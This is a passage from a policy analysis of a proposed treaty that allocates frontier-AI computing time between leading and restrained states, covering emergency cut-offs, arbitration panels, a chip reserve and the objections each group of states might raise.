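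The leading states would follow a similar procedure when they withhold computing time. In an emergency they could cut off a suspected state immediately, but would have to notify the secretariat the same day. The cut-off would apply only to that state, not to the other 39. The EU–UK agreement similarly lets a government impose certain trade restrictions immediately in exceptional circumstances, including restrictions to secure materials in short supply, if it informs the other side at once.

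This procedure would be too weak if a leading state itself trained a forbidden model. The general rule on breaches that radically change every party's position would have to cover that case, or the treaty would need a separate clause for it.

### Objections from the leading states

The leading states' main objection would be that they may know of a hidden training run from a source they cannot reveal, and they would refuse to let five outsiders decide whether their suspicion was good enough. But the procedure doesn't require this, because the panel would rule only on how many hours arrived. A leading state could withhold time on its own judgment and put the hours into the reserve, and neutral inspectors would then visit the suspected state. That state would lose the hours if the inspectors found a forbidden run and receive them if they found nothing. The inspectors might miss a well-hidden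 project, in which case the leading states would have supplied computing time to a state that was cheating. They could ask for a second inspection, but at some point they would have to accept that risk or give up on an enforceable quota.

The leading states could also complain that they have no real power to correct a panel, since a ruling falls only if majorities in both groups reject it, and the 40 are unlikely to vote against a ruling in their favor. This is true, but giving the leading states more power over rulings would bring back their veto. The drafters can instead limit the damage from a bad ruling. The panel would have no authority to add to the leading states' obligations, its reasoning would not bind later panels, and every suspension would expire within six months unless the state renewed it with new evidence.

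Their objection to the reserve may be the hardest to answer. The reserve requires placing advanced chips on territory they do not control, and they restrict exports of such chips partly because they fear what others would do with them. They might accept a smaller reserve in a country they all trust, but the 40 would then ask whether they could trust that country too.

### Objections from the restrained states

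The restrained states could object that the procedure takes away their only strong threat, training a frontier model, and gives them in return the right to withhold reports, a threat that may prove as weak as Antigua's. The objection is only partly right, because the second training limit gives them a stronger response and the reserve gives them some computing time even if the leading states do nothing. But a leading state that cared little about either could still wait them out. The defence of the procedure is that most of the 40 have too few chips to use a right to train frontier models, and that the right would be too dangerous in the hands of the few who could use it.

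The restrained states would also have reason, from the research on judges and wealth, to doubt that panellists would treat them fairly. Choosing panellists by lot makes it harder for the leading states to pack a panel, but it doesn't help if most people on the list come from rich countries. The restrained states should insist that half the list come from countries at their own income level. Even then, an unlucky draw could put two partisans for the same side on a panel, and in the made-up example such a panel upholds only about half of the real complaints. A state that lost could give notice again after the next missed delivery, and a new panel would hear its complaint.

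Proving a case also costs money. Article 411 requires "reliable evidence and not merely … conjecture or remote possibility" for the effects on trade, and allows only measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate". The academic article *Standing the Test of Time* calls this test narrow and says it demands strong evidence. The trade-law blog post *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* (2020) predicts that governments will probably have to hold their own court-like proceedings to prepare a case that can survive arbitration. It adds that review by neutral arbitrators before the measures take effect could seriously limit their use. Britain and the EU can afford such preparation, but many of the 40 could not. Requiring the supplier to prove delivery would remove most of this burden, since a restrained state would only need to show what it was owed and state that it had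 not arrived.

The 40 would find it harder to protect themselves from punishment outside the treaty. The drafters could add a standstill like the Montreal Protocol's, which would require the leading states to keep delivering the rest of the quota while a complaint was pending. But they could not easily stop a leading state from cutting aid, delaying an arms sale or restricting trade for reasons it called unrelated. Joint notices would spread the risk, but a panel could not rule if dependent governments were too afraid to complain.
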